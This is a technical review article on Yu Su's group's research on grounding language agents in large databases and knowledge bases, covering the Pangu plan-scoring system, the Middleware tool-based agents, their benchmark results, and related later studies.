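# Yu Su's group on tools for language agents: the Pangu and Middleware papers

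## The problem: acting on data too large for a model to read

A language agent is an AI system that uses language to reason and communicate while it acts in an environment, such as a website, a database or the rooms around a robot. Two papers from Ohio State University argue that when the environment is a very large body of data, a language model does badly if it writes its instructions freely. The model does better when a program limits what it can propose, or when it has tools for looking things up first. Yu Gu is the first author of both papers, and Yu Su, a professor at Ohio State, is the senior author. *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (Gu, Deng and Su, 2022) introduced a system named Pangu. *Middleware for LLMs* (Gu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) was a collaboration with researchers at Tsinghua University and Cisco Research.

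### What the model does not see

A relational database stores data in tables with named columns. A database in commercial use typically has dozens of tables, each with thousands of rows or more. People and programs retrieve data with queries written in SQL, a formal language. A query names the tables and columns and states the conditions a row must meet. The schema is the list of tables and columns, without the rows.

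A knowledge base stores each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity (or a plain value such as a date), as in (Ohio State University, located in, Columbus). A query follows relations from one entity to the next, and a question that needs several such steps is called multi-hop. Freebase, the knowledge base used in both papers' experiments, holds 45 million entities and 3 billion facts from more than 100 domains.

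A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard GPT-4 of June 2023, the strongest model in the Middleware experiments, had a window of about 8,000 tokens. At ten tokens per fact, Freebase's three billion facts would take up thirty billion tokens. Later models can read a million tokens or more, which is enough for a small database, but Freebase is still tens of thousands of times too large.

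The usual economy is to show the model the schema and leave out the rows. A hint from BIRD, a public collection of questions over databases, shows what then goes missing: it explains that "exclusively virtual" refers to the value F in a column named Virtual. Suppose a user asks for the schools that are exclusively virtual, and the model knows only that a table of schools has a column with that name. A reasonable query would be:

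`SELECT name FROM schools WHERE Virtual = 'Yes'`

The query uses a real table and column, its grammar is correct, and the database runs it without an error, but it returns no rows because the column contains letter codes. The schema doesn't reveal these codes, and anyone who saw the letter F without an explanation might well take it to mean "false". The empty result doesn't reliably indicate a mistake either, since it is the right answer to some questions. Gu and colleagues withheld explanations of such codes from their own agents because they considered supplying them unrealistic and thought it would remove most of the need to examine the database.

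Showing the model only the schema instead of the full data does not work for a knowledge base as large as Freebase. The Middleware paper reports that Freebase's schema is itself so large that prompting a model directly does not produce reasonable queries.

### Grounding

Su, in *Language agents*, an essay of September 2023, describes the general problem as grounding. Given an utterance *u* (a request in ordinary language) and an environment *E*, the task is to find a plan *p* that does in *E* what *u* means:

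(*u*, *E*) → *p*, such that ⟦*p*⟧ = ⟦*u*⟧ in *E*

The double brackets stand for the interpretation of an expression in the environment, which for a query is the set of answers it returns. In the school example, *p* is the query with the value F in place of "Yes". Another school database may use different codes, in which case the same *u* needs a different *p*.

In the Pangu paper, Gu and colleagues distinguish a plan's grammaticality (it obeys the rules of the query language) from its faithfulness (the environment can execute it). A plan with both properties is valid, but it can still be wrong, like the query with "Yes".

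Su's group gives two reasons why training on more text does not solve the problem. First, planning languages vary widely, from SQL to web service calls to robot commands, and a model's training data may contain few examples of any given one. Second, an environment can be in a practically unlimited number of states, and some environments change constantly. For example, a model can learn SQL from its training data, but that data cannot include changes made to a table after training.

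Researchers traditionally used the term "semantic parsing" for translating requests into executable queries. Su prefers "grounded language understanding" because the plan may have little literal overlap with the request. For example, "get me a cup of coffee" becomes a series of turns, steps and grasps. The two papers deal with this kind of grounding. Su also uses "grounding" to mean tying an agent's statements to the material in its context, as when a search engine cites pages for what it writes.

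### Three existing routes

The most direct approach is to convert the environment, or the relevant part of it, to text and paste it into the prompt. This can work well for a small database. For a large one, a person or program must first select the relevant part, which already requires much of the understanding needed to answer the question. Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 200 Freebase triples from within three hops of the question's entities, chosen for their similarity to the question, and the answers scored close to zero. Pasting also doesn't guarantee that the resulting query is valid, and a model needs many examples if it has to learn from them how the pasted text relates to the request.

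Other systems let the model write a draft without seeing the environment, then repair it. In KB-Binder, a 2023 system that Gu and Su co-authored, the model drafted a program with invented but plausible names, and software then searched the knowledge base for real names that fit. This kind of repair can correct a name, but it has more trouble with a draft that has the wrong structure, such as one that uses a single relation where the knowledge base needs two in a row. KB-Binder also looked for real relations only within two hops of the entities in the question, so on longer questions many of its drafts matched nothing.

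Constrained decoding limits which tokens a language model can choose as it writes. A model normally gives each possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it, *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), and then picks one. Under constrained decoding, a program first removes the tokens that would break a set of rules, and the model picks from the rest. If the rules are those of SQL, every finished query is grammatical. If the program also checks the environment, it can ensure that the query will run. Gu and Su had already built a system of this kind for knowledge bases, ArcaneQA.

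Gu and colleagues object to constrained decoding even when it blocks invalid plans, because the model still commits to each token without seeing the whole plan. One early mistake, such as the wrong function name, can spoil everything after it. Engineers also have to adapt the controls to each query language or environment. The group also warns that an attacker may try to manipulate a system that writes SQL into producing a harmful command, and it is hard to tell from a partly written query whether the next few tokens will produce one.

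In Pangu, a program builds valid plans and the model only scores them. The Middleware paper instead lets the model decide what to do and gives it tools for exploring the data before it commits to an answer.

### The ReAct loop and the F1 score

The Middleware agents run on ReAct, a scheme that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. At each step the model writes a thought in ordinary language and an action, which is a call to one of its tools. Software executes the call and adds the result, the observation, to the prompt, and the model continues from there. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the context at step *t* is

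*c*ₜ = (*â*₁, *o*₁, …, *â*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

where each *â* is a thought joined to an action and each *o* is an observation. The model's policy maps *c*ₜ to the next pair *â*ₜ.

For the school question, the first thought might be that the values in the Virtual column are unknown. The action would be a call that lists them, and the observation would be a handful of codes, including F. The list rules out "Yes" as a value, but the model must still work out which code means exclusively virtual.

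Some other tool-using systems of the time fixed the order of the calls in advance, or had the model write the whole sequence before any of it ran. In ReAct, each call can depend on what the last one returned. But Yao and colleagues designed ReAct for simple tools such as a Wikipedia search. According to the Middleware paper, when tools need several exact arguments, the model is more likely to write an action that is invalid and does not match its own thought.

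Questions over a knowledge base often have several right answers, and both papers therefore grade systems by F1. Precision, *P*, is the share of the returned answers that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the correct answers that the system returned. Then

F1 = 100 × 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If there are four correct schools and a system returns only two of them, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is about 67%. A system that returns only wrong answers scores 0, even if its query was valid.

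### Su's view of tools

In the 2023 essay, Su listed three purposes of tools for a language agent: providing up-to-date or domain-specific information, providing abilities the agent lacks or is weak in (such as exact calculation and route planning), and letting it act in the real world. He proposed two measures of success, robustness (whether the agent uses the right tool at the right time in the right way) and flexibility (how easily one can add a new tool). He saw progress on flexibility but thought no existing system was sufficiently robust. In *Language Agents*, a 2024 conference tutorial outline, Su, Yang and colleagues still described robustness as a significant challenge.

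The Middleware approach gains some of its robustness by giving up flexibility. The researchers had to invent its tools by hand, one set for databases and another for knowledge bases, and a new kind of environment would need its own set.

The essay's most important distinction for safety is between read-only tools, such as a calculator, and tools that change the state of the world, such as one that sends email. Misusing a read-only tool puts wrong or irrelevant information into the agent's context, which may or may not affect what follows, while misusing a state-changing tool can do harm immediately. Su's example is an agent that mishears "Sara" as "Satya" and sends a meeting invitation to the chief executive. He considers proper human involvement "indispensable" for state-changing tools and points to Microsoft Outlook's conversational interface, which asks the user to confirm before it takes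 any such action. He concedes that constant confirmation becomes a burden and that nobody has a good general solution to the trade-off.

Read-only tools also carry some danger. Su cites a study from his group which found that models readily accept outside information that contradicts what they learned in training if it is coherent and convincing. He infers that a malicious tool could easily deceive them.

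The experiments in both papers involve answering questions, so they provide evidence about how reliably an agent reads data but almost none about whether it can safely change it. SQL can delete records as well as retrieve them. Gu and colleagues noted that Pangu's program could exclude harmful operations from the plans it offers the model, but they left this for future work.

In a 2024 talk, *A holistic and critical look at language agents*, Su said that agent safety research is "far behind agent development and deployment" and named irreversible actions among the new risks. He also presented one technical response, a web agent named WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts the outcome of each candidate click before the agent makes any of them. Trying the clicks on the live site would be slower and could have irreversible effects. Su repeated in *Computer Use* in 2025 that safety research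 was far behind.

### Later statements, 2025 and 2026

Su still holds that every environment has details that a model cannot know beforehand. In his 2025 essay, he compares the labels and workflows of websites to the schema names in a database, which its administrator chooses. He concludes that reliable agents will be modular systems with adaptive parts, and he expects the boundary between the model and the other modules to keep moving. Tools are still included, since his definition of a computer-use agent covers programming interfaces and command lines as well as clicking and typing.

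Su has moved further on whether an agent should choose from a list. His group's early web agents, Mind2Web and SeeAct, selected their next action from multiple-choice options. By his 2025 talk *The Intelligence Feedback Loop*, their successor worked from screenshots alone and acted on pixels, and a slide was headed "Minimalist design is the most generalizable". This is in tension with the Middleware variant in which the model picks from permitted actions. But his reasons were mostly about the web, where the text behind a page is noisy and incomplete (95.9 percent of home pages have accessibility errors) and feeding it to a model takes time and money. Databases and knowledge bases have exact query interfaces, so his argument doesn't directly apply to them.

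The larger shift is toward having the agent do the adapting. In an early example from the 2024 talk, a model learned to use tools by simulated trial and error instead of only reading their documentation. Fine-tuning on the resulting examples raised a small Mistral model from 30.1 to 76.8 percent correct, while GPT-4 scored 60.8 percent without them. In the talk AI Engineer published as *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026), Su described every company as a "micro-world" with its own local physics, which an agent has to learn on the job.

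He now pursues this at NeoCognition, a company he founded with Gu and Xiang Deng, his two co-authors on the Pangu paper. NeoCognition (2026) announced 40 million dollars of seed funding in April. In a statement carried by Pulse 2.0's *NeoCognition*, Su said that agents that build a model of their own micro-world "would eliminate the extensive manual customization required by current models". Building tools by hand for each environment is customization of this kind, and the Middleware paper had already suggested automatic tool-making as a direction for later research. Su's forecast is a founder's statement made while announcing investment, and is much weaker evidence than the group's published measurements of what hand-built constraints and tools can do.

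## Pangu: the model scores valid plans instead of writing them

Pangu's program builds longer and longer queries from what it finds in the knowledge base and uses the model's scores to choose which ones to extend. Gu and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award for this work at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### The search, step by step

The search starts from a set of initial plans, *P*₀. For a knowledge base, these are the entities in the question, which a separate tool, the entity linker, picks out. Four operations then repeat:

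1. The program executes each current plan, finds the relations and types attached to the results, and lists the valid plans that are one step longer. This list is *C*ₜ.
2. The model scores every plan in *C*ₜ against the question *u*.
3. The program keeps the *K* plans with the highest scores and drops the rest. *K* is the beam size.
4. If the best new plan scores lower than the best plan of the previous step, the search stops and returns the earlier plan.

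Plans are nested expressions. JOIN follows a relation from an entity or a set, AND keeps the members two sets share, and ARGMAX picks the member with the highest value of some property. The program can also add a count, a minimum or a numerical comparison.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the search with the question "What is the latest released computer emulator developed in Java?" and a beam size of 1. The only initial plan is the entity Java. The program finds every relation connected to Java and lists a plan for each, and the model prefers

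`(JOIN LanguagesUsed Java)`

which returns the things written in Java. The program executes this plan and looks at what surrounds the results. It can now restrict them to the type ComputerEmulator or to the broader ComputerSoftware, or follow a relation named ReadBy. The word "emulator" in the question favors

`(AND ComputerEmulator (JOIN LanguagesUsed Java))`

At the third step the model chooses the plan that sorts these emulators by date:

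`(ARGMAX (AND ComputerEmulator (JOIN LanguagesUsed Java)) LatestReleaseDate)`

The program then lists still longer plans, such as one that counts the results. They all score lower, so it returns the ARGMAX plan.

### How the model scores a plan

The search works only if the scores come in the right order. Let *G*ₜ be the correct sub-plans at step *t*, and *c*′ the complete correct plan. The score *s* should meet three conditions:

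- *s*(*u*, *c*₁) > *s*(*u*, *c*₂) for *c*₁ in *G*ₜ and *c*₂ in *G*ₜ₋₁. A correct sub-plan beats a shorter correct one, so the search doesn't stop too soon.
- *s*(*u*, *c*₁) > *s*(*u*, *c*₂) for *c*₁ in *G*ₜ and *c*₂ in *C*ₜ but not in *G*ₜ. A correct sub-plan beats the wrong ones at the same step.
- *s*(*u*, *c*′) > *s*(*u*, *c*) for every other plan *c*. The complete plan beats everything, including its own extensions.

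Gu and colleagues trained smaller models to produce this order. At each step, training converts the candidates' scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and raises the probability of the correct sub-plans. An extra step after the complete plan teaches the model to rank that plan above longer ones.

The score itself depends on the type of model. BERT, which reads text but does not write it, takes in the question and the plan together, and a small added layer converts its internal summary of the pair into a number. T5 reads one text and writes another, so the score is the probability that it answers the pair with a particular token that had no use in its original training. For Codex, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it is given, the researchers did no training and put example questions with their plans in the prompt. The score is

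*s*(*u*, *c*) = *P*(*c* | *u*) × 0.7ⁿ

where *n* is the number of times the plan uses its most frequent relation. The factor is there because Codex otherwise favored plans that repeat a relation. A plan that uses one relation twice keeps 49 percent of its probability, against 70 percent for a plan without repeats.

*P*(*c* | *u*) is the model's own probability of generating the plan, so with Codex, Pangu still relies on the model as a generator but restricts it to the program's list. Such a score can be informative even about answers the model can't generate. In one experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small model learned to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once. It could not generate a single correct cycle, but a score computed from its generation probabilities accurately distinguished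 correct cycles from incorrect ones. Unlike Codex, which had only a prompt, that model was trained for the task.

### Results from 2022

Gu and colleagues tested Pangu on three sets of questions over Freebase. GrailQA, the largest, deliberately includes subject areas absent from the training questions and new combinations of familiar relations. GraphQ also tests unfamiliar material, but has far less training data. WebQSP's test questions are mostly simple ones from Google's query logs and resemble those in its training set. The table gives F1 scores.

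| Dataset | Training questions | Best earlier system | Pangu with BERT-base | Pangu with T5-3B | Pangu with Codex, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 44,337 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 56.3 |
| GraphQ | 2,381 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 62.2 | 42.8 |
| WebQSP | 3,098 | 78.8 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 45.9 |

The gains are largest where test questions differ most from training questions. On GrailQA questions from unseen subject areas, Pangu with T5-3B scored 78.5, compared with 73.9 for the best earlier system. On questions that resemble the training data, Pangu scored 88.8 and the same earlier system scored 90.6. With Codex and only ten labeled examples, Pangu beat the earlier record on GraphQ but was far behind on the other two datasets.

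In a separate test of how many examples each system needs, the researchers cut GrailQA's training set to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 questions and counted how often the predicted plan matched the reference plan exactly. With a single example, Pangu with Codex was right more than half the time. UnifiedSKG, a system in which T5 writes the plan freely, did much worse than Pangu with the same T5 model because most of its plans were invalid when examples were scarce. All the systems in this test received the correct entities, which removed Pangu's most common source of failure.

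In 200 wrong answers by the T5-3B version, 62 percent of the errors came from entities that the linker had missed. If the linker does not find Java, for example, the right plan never appears on the list for the model to score. Another 12.5 percent came from stopping at the wrong point. With Codex, missed entities caused only 22 percent of the errors, while wrong relations or types, missing conditions, missing relations and wrong functions together made up 64 percent. Gu and colleagues note that Codex tended to prefer short plans. The scoring method probably contributes to this, since a product of probabilities usually shrinks as a plan gets longer, but the search requires longer correct plans to score higher than shorter ones.

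Pangu is also slow. It took about twice as long and used about twice as much memory as ArcaneQA, the group's earlier constrained-decoding system. A generator runs the model once for each token of the plan, but Pangu's computation grows with the number of candidates. For Codex, the researchers capped the list of candidates at 1,000 and kept only two plans at each step, which they say reduced accuracy somewhat.

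### The comparison with constrained decoding

ArcaneQA's plans are also always valid, because its constraints cover both the grammar and the contents of the knowledge base. With BERT-base in both systems, ArcaneQA scored 73.7 on GrailQA, 34.3 on GraphQ and 75.6 on WebQSP, all lower than Pangu's scores, so validity can't explain the gaps.

Gu and colleagues attribute them partly to the model choosing one token at a time without a global view. One test question asks which TV song Neil Diamond composed. ArcaneQA correctly began with the things Diamond composed, but then wrote JOIN where the right plan has AND, and returned recordings.

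Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model gives JOIN a probability of 0.6 and AND 0.4. After AND, it gives the type "TV song" 0.9. After JOIN, the rules allow only the relation that leads to recordings, and the model gives that relation just 0.05. The complete plans then have these probabilities:

- AND, TV song: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- JOIN, recordings: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03

A decoder that always takes the likelier token writes JOIN and can then only produce the plan for recordings, although the model gives that plan one-twelfth the probability of the AND plan. Comparing complete plans selects the AND plan, the one for the TV song. A decoder that kept both beginnings would also select it, provided it used the original probabilities. If it rescaled the probabilities of the allowed tokens to add up to 1, the JOIN plan would score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the AND plan at most 0.4,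 so the decoder would wrongly select the JOIN plan.

The paper's other explanation is that a generator memorizes the plans it saw in training. ArcaneQA assigned very different probabilities to seen and unseen plans, while Pangu assigned about the same probabilities to both.

Pangu avoids the problem only in part, since it also discards unfinished plans. With a beam size of 1, if another relation had narrowly outscored LanguagesUsed at the first step of the Java question, Pangu would have permanently lost the right answer. But it makes fewer such choices and has more information for each one. It can score `(JOIN LanguagesUsed Java)` as a complete query with its own results, whereas a model writing token by token has to choose among fragments such as an opening bracket followed by AND, which mean nothing yet. In *Grounding Language Models to Real-World Environments*, a set of slides on Pangu,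 Su lists two assumptions behind this: that complex plans can be built from smaller ones, and that each step offers far fewer valid options than token-by-token writing does.

A sub-plan may still be hard to judge before the plan is finished, particularly when the question doesn't mention the relation needed for the first step. On GrailQA's development questions, Pangu with T5-3B scored 87.0 when the correct plan had one relation, 78.4 with two and 48.1 with three. With three relations, it no longer led the best competitor. Discarding correct sub-plans early may be one cause of the drop, but longer questions are also harder for other reasons.

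### How accurate the judge must be

The main objection to Pangu is that choosing from a list helps only if the judge is accurate. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate. Su was a co-author. Their model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote SQL for 400 questions from Spider, a public set of database questions, and 300 from the harder BIRD. They compared three ways of using a judge:

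- Re-ranking scores several finished queries and returns the best.
- Iterative correction asks the model to revise the best query, for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds a query clause by clause. It rates each clause by having the model finish the query and judging the results.

The researchers first simulated judges of different quality. Each simulated judge compared a query's results with the correct results, then reversed its score in a chosen share of cases. The judge had to be about 80 percent accurate before all three methods beat having the model write one query. Tree search did worse than the other two up to that level and overtook them at 90 percent. Iterative correction usually needed a perfect judge to clearly outperform re-ranking. Chen and colleagues conclude that tree search and iterative correction need a judge with at least 90 percent accuracy to improve decently on re-ranking.

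Real judges fell short when given one right and one wrong query. GPT-4 Turbo scored the right one higher about 76 percent of the time on both sets. CodeLlama-13B did so 58 percent of the time on Spider and 49 percent on BIRD, about the same as chance. In half of the 50 BIRD mistakes that the researchers examined, CodeLlama had scored a query that would not run higher than the right one. Automatically rejecting such queries raised its accuracy to 79 percent on both sets, and also showing it the first five rows of each result raised it to 84 percent on Spider and 80 percent on BIRD. With the same two aids, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached about 90 percent.

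Even so, the complex methods brought no statistically significant gain over re-ranking with any real judge. Tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. On Spider, the researchers examined 37 questions that re-ranking got right and iterative correction got wrong. In 15 of them, iterative correction found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues count Pangu as tree search, but the 90 percent threshold does not apply to it directly. In their experiments a language model wrote the candidates, many of which were invalid. Pangu's program only produces queries that will run, so it already has the benefit of their most effective fix. However, they found in preliminary tests that models were poor at judging unfinished queries, which Pangu's model has to do at every step. Errors also add up. With a beam size of 1 and independent errors,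 a judge that picks the right sub-plan 90 percent of the time gets through three steps 73 percent of the time, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time gets through 51 percent of the time.

### Do models judge better than they write?

Pangu's design assumes that judging is easier for a model than writing. In 2024 the evidence for this was mixed at best. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) found that language models struggled to tell their better answers from their worse ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures the gap between generating and selecting right answers as the share of questions for which a model produces a right answer in at least one attempt, minus the share for which the system selects one.

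Newer models seem to judge better. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write passages that could have appeared in a given historical setting, then showed each model its own weak answers beside authentic ones. Every reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) picked the authentic text more often than chance, with accuracies from 71 to 84 percent. The researchers suggest that reasoning may have changed the balance between writing and judging since 2024, or that historical imitation may be unusually easy to criticize. Imitating old prose is very different from querying Freebase, and 84 percent is still below Chen and colleagues' threshold.

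A result in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* supports Pangu's use of a program to list the valid plans. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked them either to judge whether one word fits the rule or to list every word that does. As model size grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 60 to 77 for judging but only from 26 to 48 for listing. The models' mistakes were mostly omissions, which Pangu avoids by having a program list the relations. But the same models scored about 99 when they could write a small program for the rule, and letting GPT-5.1 reason first cut its gap between judging and listing from 26 points to 1. A current model with a code tool might therefore do much of the listing itself.

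The advantage of judging also varies by task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews work in which it disappears or reverses, and cites evidence that systems built on it are fragile when the judge is imperfect. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that search helps where there is a reliable check on the final answer, as in mathematics or code with tests. With a weak judge, more search can lower accuracy, because it finds more wrong answers that the judge scores highly. Questions over Freebase have no reliable check on the answer, since running a query proves only that the query is valid.

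### Filtering out harmful SQL

Gu and colleagues suggested that Pangu's program could leave harmful SQL commands off its list, but they did not test this because their knowledge-base queries only read data. The idea is sound for whole classes of commands, because the model cannot choose a command that is not listed, whatever an attacker writes in the question.

Even so, this gives Pangu less of an advantage over a generator than it seems to. A system that lets the model write freely can check the complete query before running it, or connect to the database through an account that has no permission to delete. A ban on commands also doesn't stop a harmless-looking query from reading private data. And because Pangu finds its next candidates by executing the current plans, the search itself could do damage when those plans include actions that change the environment.

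Moving Pangu to SQL would also raise a more ordinary problem. The paper proposes starting from database values that the question mentions and finding them by matching text, but text matching would find nothing for the "exclusively virtual" schools.

### Web agents without a list

Pangu needs a complete and accurate list of what is possible. Freebase can supply one, but a web page often can't. The group's web agent Mind2Web (May 2023) drew its multiple-choice options from a page's underlying code, and SeeAct (January 2024) added a screenshot. Their successor, SeeAct-V (August 2024), uses only screenshots and has no options to choose from. It describes the element to act on in words, such as "the hollow heart under the shirt", and a second model, UGround, converts the description into a position on the screen.

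Su gave two reasons for the change. The first is the cost of feeding page code to a model, which matters most on long tasks because it adds up at every step. The second is that the code is noisy and incomplete. This is a problem for Pangu's approach because a list drawn from such code may lack the right button or label it wrongly. SeeAct-V outperformed the earlier systems, and most of its remaining mistakes were in deciding what to do, not in finding the right spot on the screen.

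The group kept using scores after it gave up the lists. WebDreamer, the agent that predicts the outcome of a click before making it, scores each predicted outcome and takes the action with the highest score. In Su's example of shopping for a disk, clicking "Electronics" gets 0.8 and clicking "Office Products" gets 0.4. Su still listed how to judge a partial plan as an open question.

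## Middleware for databases: looking up values before writing SQL

In the Middleware approach, the model can list the values in the Virtual column before it writes a query, so it does not depend on text matching to find the value F.

Gu and colleagues required that the tools together cover most of what an agent needs to do in its environment, and that each tool be easy to call, so that the model mostly fills in slots such as a table name. Navigational tools look things up, and functional tools perform or check the steps that make up an answer. The researchers designed both kinds from their own expertise and from the way people look for information, for example by searching for a keyword to find the right column. They acknowledged that better results would require a more principled way of designing tools.

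### Twelve tools and an error message

The prompt already contains the schema, so the database tools deal mainly with the contents of the tables.

| Type | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | `find_columns_containing_value` | Lists the columns that contain an exact value |
| Navigational | `find_columns_containing_value_fuzzy` | Does the same for approximate matches |
| Navigational | `get_distinct_values` | Lists the different values in a column |
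| Navigational | `is_value_in_column` | Checks whether a column contains a value |
| Navigational | `get_date_format` | Returns an example date from a column |
| Navigational | `search_by_SQL` | Runs a query that the model writes |
| Functional | `from`, `where`, `select`, `group_by`, `having`, `order_by` | Each checks one clause of the final query |

The `where` tool checks that the clause is legal and that some rows meet its conditions. The model must call the functional tools in a fixed order (for instance, `from` before `where`), but it can call a navigational tool at any point.

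When a call fails, the software adds the error message from the database program, SQLite, to the prompt and asks the model to try again. This method, called error feedback, depends on the model's ability to correct itself, and Gu and colleagues warn that a weak model may repeat the same mistake. For databases, they did not have the model pick its actions from a list, because the possible arguments range from a fragment of SQL to a complete query and are hard to list.

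The following steps illustrate how an agent might answer the question about exclusively virtual schools. They are invented, not taken from the experiment.

1. The model calls `get_distinct_values(schools, Virtual)`, and the tool returns F, N and P.
2. The model guesses that F stands for "fully virtual" and calls `from("FROM schools")`.
3. It calls `where("WHERE Virtul = 'F'")`, with a spelling mistake. SQLite reports that there is no such column, and the software asks for another attempt.
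4. The model corrects the spelling, and the tool confirms that some rows match.
5. The model calls `select("SELECT name")` and returns the complete query.

The `where` tool would also have revealed the problem with the earlier "Yes" query, because no row matches. But no tool would report a problem if the model used N, which also matches rows.

### Results on BIRD

Gu and colleagues tested the agents on BIRD's 1,534 development questions, without the supplied hints. BIRD's databases average 549,000 rows, compared with about 2,000 in the older Spider set. The researchers labeled by hand whether each question required looking at the database's contents. They counted this as unnecessary if every value in the question exactly matched one in the database. By this rule, 496 questions required it and 1,038 did not.

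Su's group compared Middleware with a prompt that contained only the schema and with StructGPT, an earlier system that calls its tools in a fixed order. StructGPT's tools give no information about the contents of the database tables. The table shows the percentage of questions for which GPT-4's query returned the same result as the reference query.

| System | Contents needed (496) | Contents not needed (1,038) | All questions |
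|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 13.8 | 38.2 | 30.4 |
| StructGPT | 13.5 | 40.7 | 31.8 |
| Middleware | 38.3 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| Schema and hints | 41.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 with the tools reaches 2.8 times the performance of the best baseline. That figure applies to the 496 questions that need the database's contents, of which Middleware answered 38.3 percent correctly (about 190) and the schema-only prompt 13.8 percent (about 68). Over all 1,534 questions, Middleware scored 42.9 percent, 1.35 times StructGPT's 31.8 percent. With GPT-3.5, the gain on the 496 questions was smaller, from 10.9 to 19.8 percent.

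On the questions that needed the contents, 93.1 percent of GPT-4's schema-only queries were valid, but only 13.8 percent were right.

The tools made up for most of what the hints would have provided. In the paper's table, GPT-4 with only the schema scored 16.5 points below GPT-4 with the schema and hints, and Middleware reduced the gap to 4.0 points. For GPT-3.5, the gap fell from 11.7 to 3.4 points. (The paper's text gives 15.5 instead of 16.5 and 3.3 instead of 3.4.) The researchers did not test Middleware with hints, so these figures don't show how much hints would help an agent that already has tools.

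A simpler alternative is to paste sample rows into the prompt. On 100 questions that required knowing the database contents, GPT-4 scored 12 percent with the schema alone, 22 percent with ten rows per table and 9 percent with twenty. Middleware scored 39 percent. The drop at twenty rows may be partly due to GPT-4's small context window, since the average prompt had grown to about 8,460 tokens. A current model would not have that problem, but ten or twenty rows from a large table can still easily miss the value a query needs.

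Two stronger text-to-SQL systems, DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL, scored 22 and 11 percent with GPT-4 on 100 questions. These appear to be the same 100 as before, because the schema-only prompt again scored 12 percent. Both systems had worked examples in their prompts, while Middleware had none. But Gu and colleagues had to adapt both systems to work without the hints their designers had relied on in their BIRD submissions.

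Middleware needed more tokens, rounds and time to achieve its accuracy. It used an average of 14,257 input tokens and 7.1 rounds per question and took 15.5 seconds, while the schema-only prompt used 1,297 tokens and one round and took 2.5 seconds.

### What the tool-removal test shows

To find out which tools mattered, Gu and colleagues used 50 of the 100 questions to test the effect of removing the four tools that GPT-4 used most. These were the two searches for a value, as well as `get_distinct_values` and `is_value_in_column`. Accuracy fell from 38 to 22 percent, or from 19 correct answers to 11. Removing only `get_distinct_values` lowered the number of correct answers by three, and removing any other one of the four lowered it by two or fewer. The researchers attribute these small losses to overlap between the tools.

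Some of this could be chance. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, 2026) ran a newer database agent several times on the same tasks and found that about a fifth of the outcomes changed between any two runs. On 50 questions that would be ten changes, and if each were equally likely to go either way, the number of correct answers would typically shift by about three. By this rough standard, the single-tool results can't be distinguished from chance, but a loss of eight questions probably can.

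Even so, the agent had not lost access to the data, because `search_by_SQL` was still available. With it, the model could have written

`SELECT DISTINCT Virtual FROM schools`

and received the same list of codes that `get_distinct_values` returns. Searching every column for a value is harder to replace, since the model would have to write a condition for each column. The test therefore suggests that GPT-4, as of 2023, explored a database better with ready-made tools than with queries of its own. It does not show that the ready-made tools gave it information it couldn't otherwise get.

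The Middleware paper also doesn't show that an agent needs all twelve tools. The researchers never ran an agent with `search_by_SQL` alone and never removed the functional tools. A model that is better at writing exploratory queries might need only `search_by_SQL`.

### Specialized tools and plain SQL with newer models

Database agents still look at the data before they answer. *FlexSQL* (Pham, He and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent one tool that lists a column's values and another that searches a column for a keyword, much like Middleware's tools. In the paper's example, a user asks for patents in materials science from a database with 48 tables. No table or column has that name, so the agent has to discover that the codes MS-01 to MS-09 in the field_code column stand for materials science.

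Pham and colleagues also compared specialized tools with plain query access. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions from Spider 2.0, a test based on large company databases. With a single tool for running queries, it answered 57.7 percent correctly. With FlexSQL's tools and instructions for exploring the database, it answered 66.0 percent, though the average time rose from 217 to 289 seconds. This comparison is the closest thing to the missing Middleware experiment, and its results support specialized tools. But the tools and instructions were added together, so the instructions alone might have produced part of the gain.

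A stronger model can do very well with plain SQL. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a read-only query tool that could also print the schema with three sample rows per table, and told it to run at most eight queries before answering. The model answered 95.6 to 97.4 percent of 227 questions correctly on databases published after its training data ended. Specialized tools could have improved accuracy only slightly on questions like these, though the researchers did not test any, and the questions were easier than BIRD's.

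In the experiment by Khoeurn and colleagues, an agent had a translator that turned requests in business vocabulary into SQL. The translator's output was also the only place where the agent could see the real names of tables and columns. The researchers replaced the translator with a lookup tool that returned the real names and wrote no SQL. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on 197 tasks, the agent succeeded 64.8 percent of the time with the translator, 58.2 percent with neither tool and 83.1 percent with the lookup. Only removing the translator would have made it seem slightly useful, but the agent needed the names and did better without the translation. The agent also did better with the lookup in all eight combinations of model and database, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

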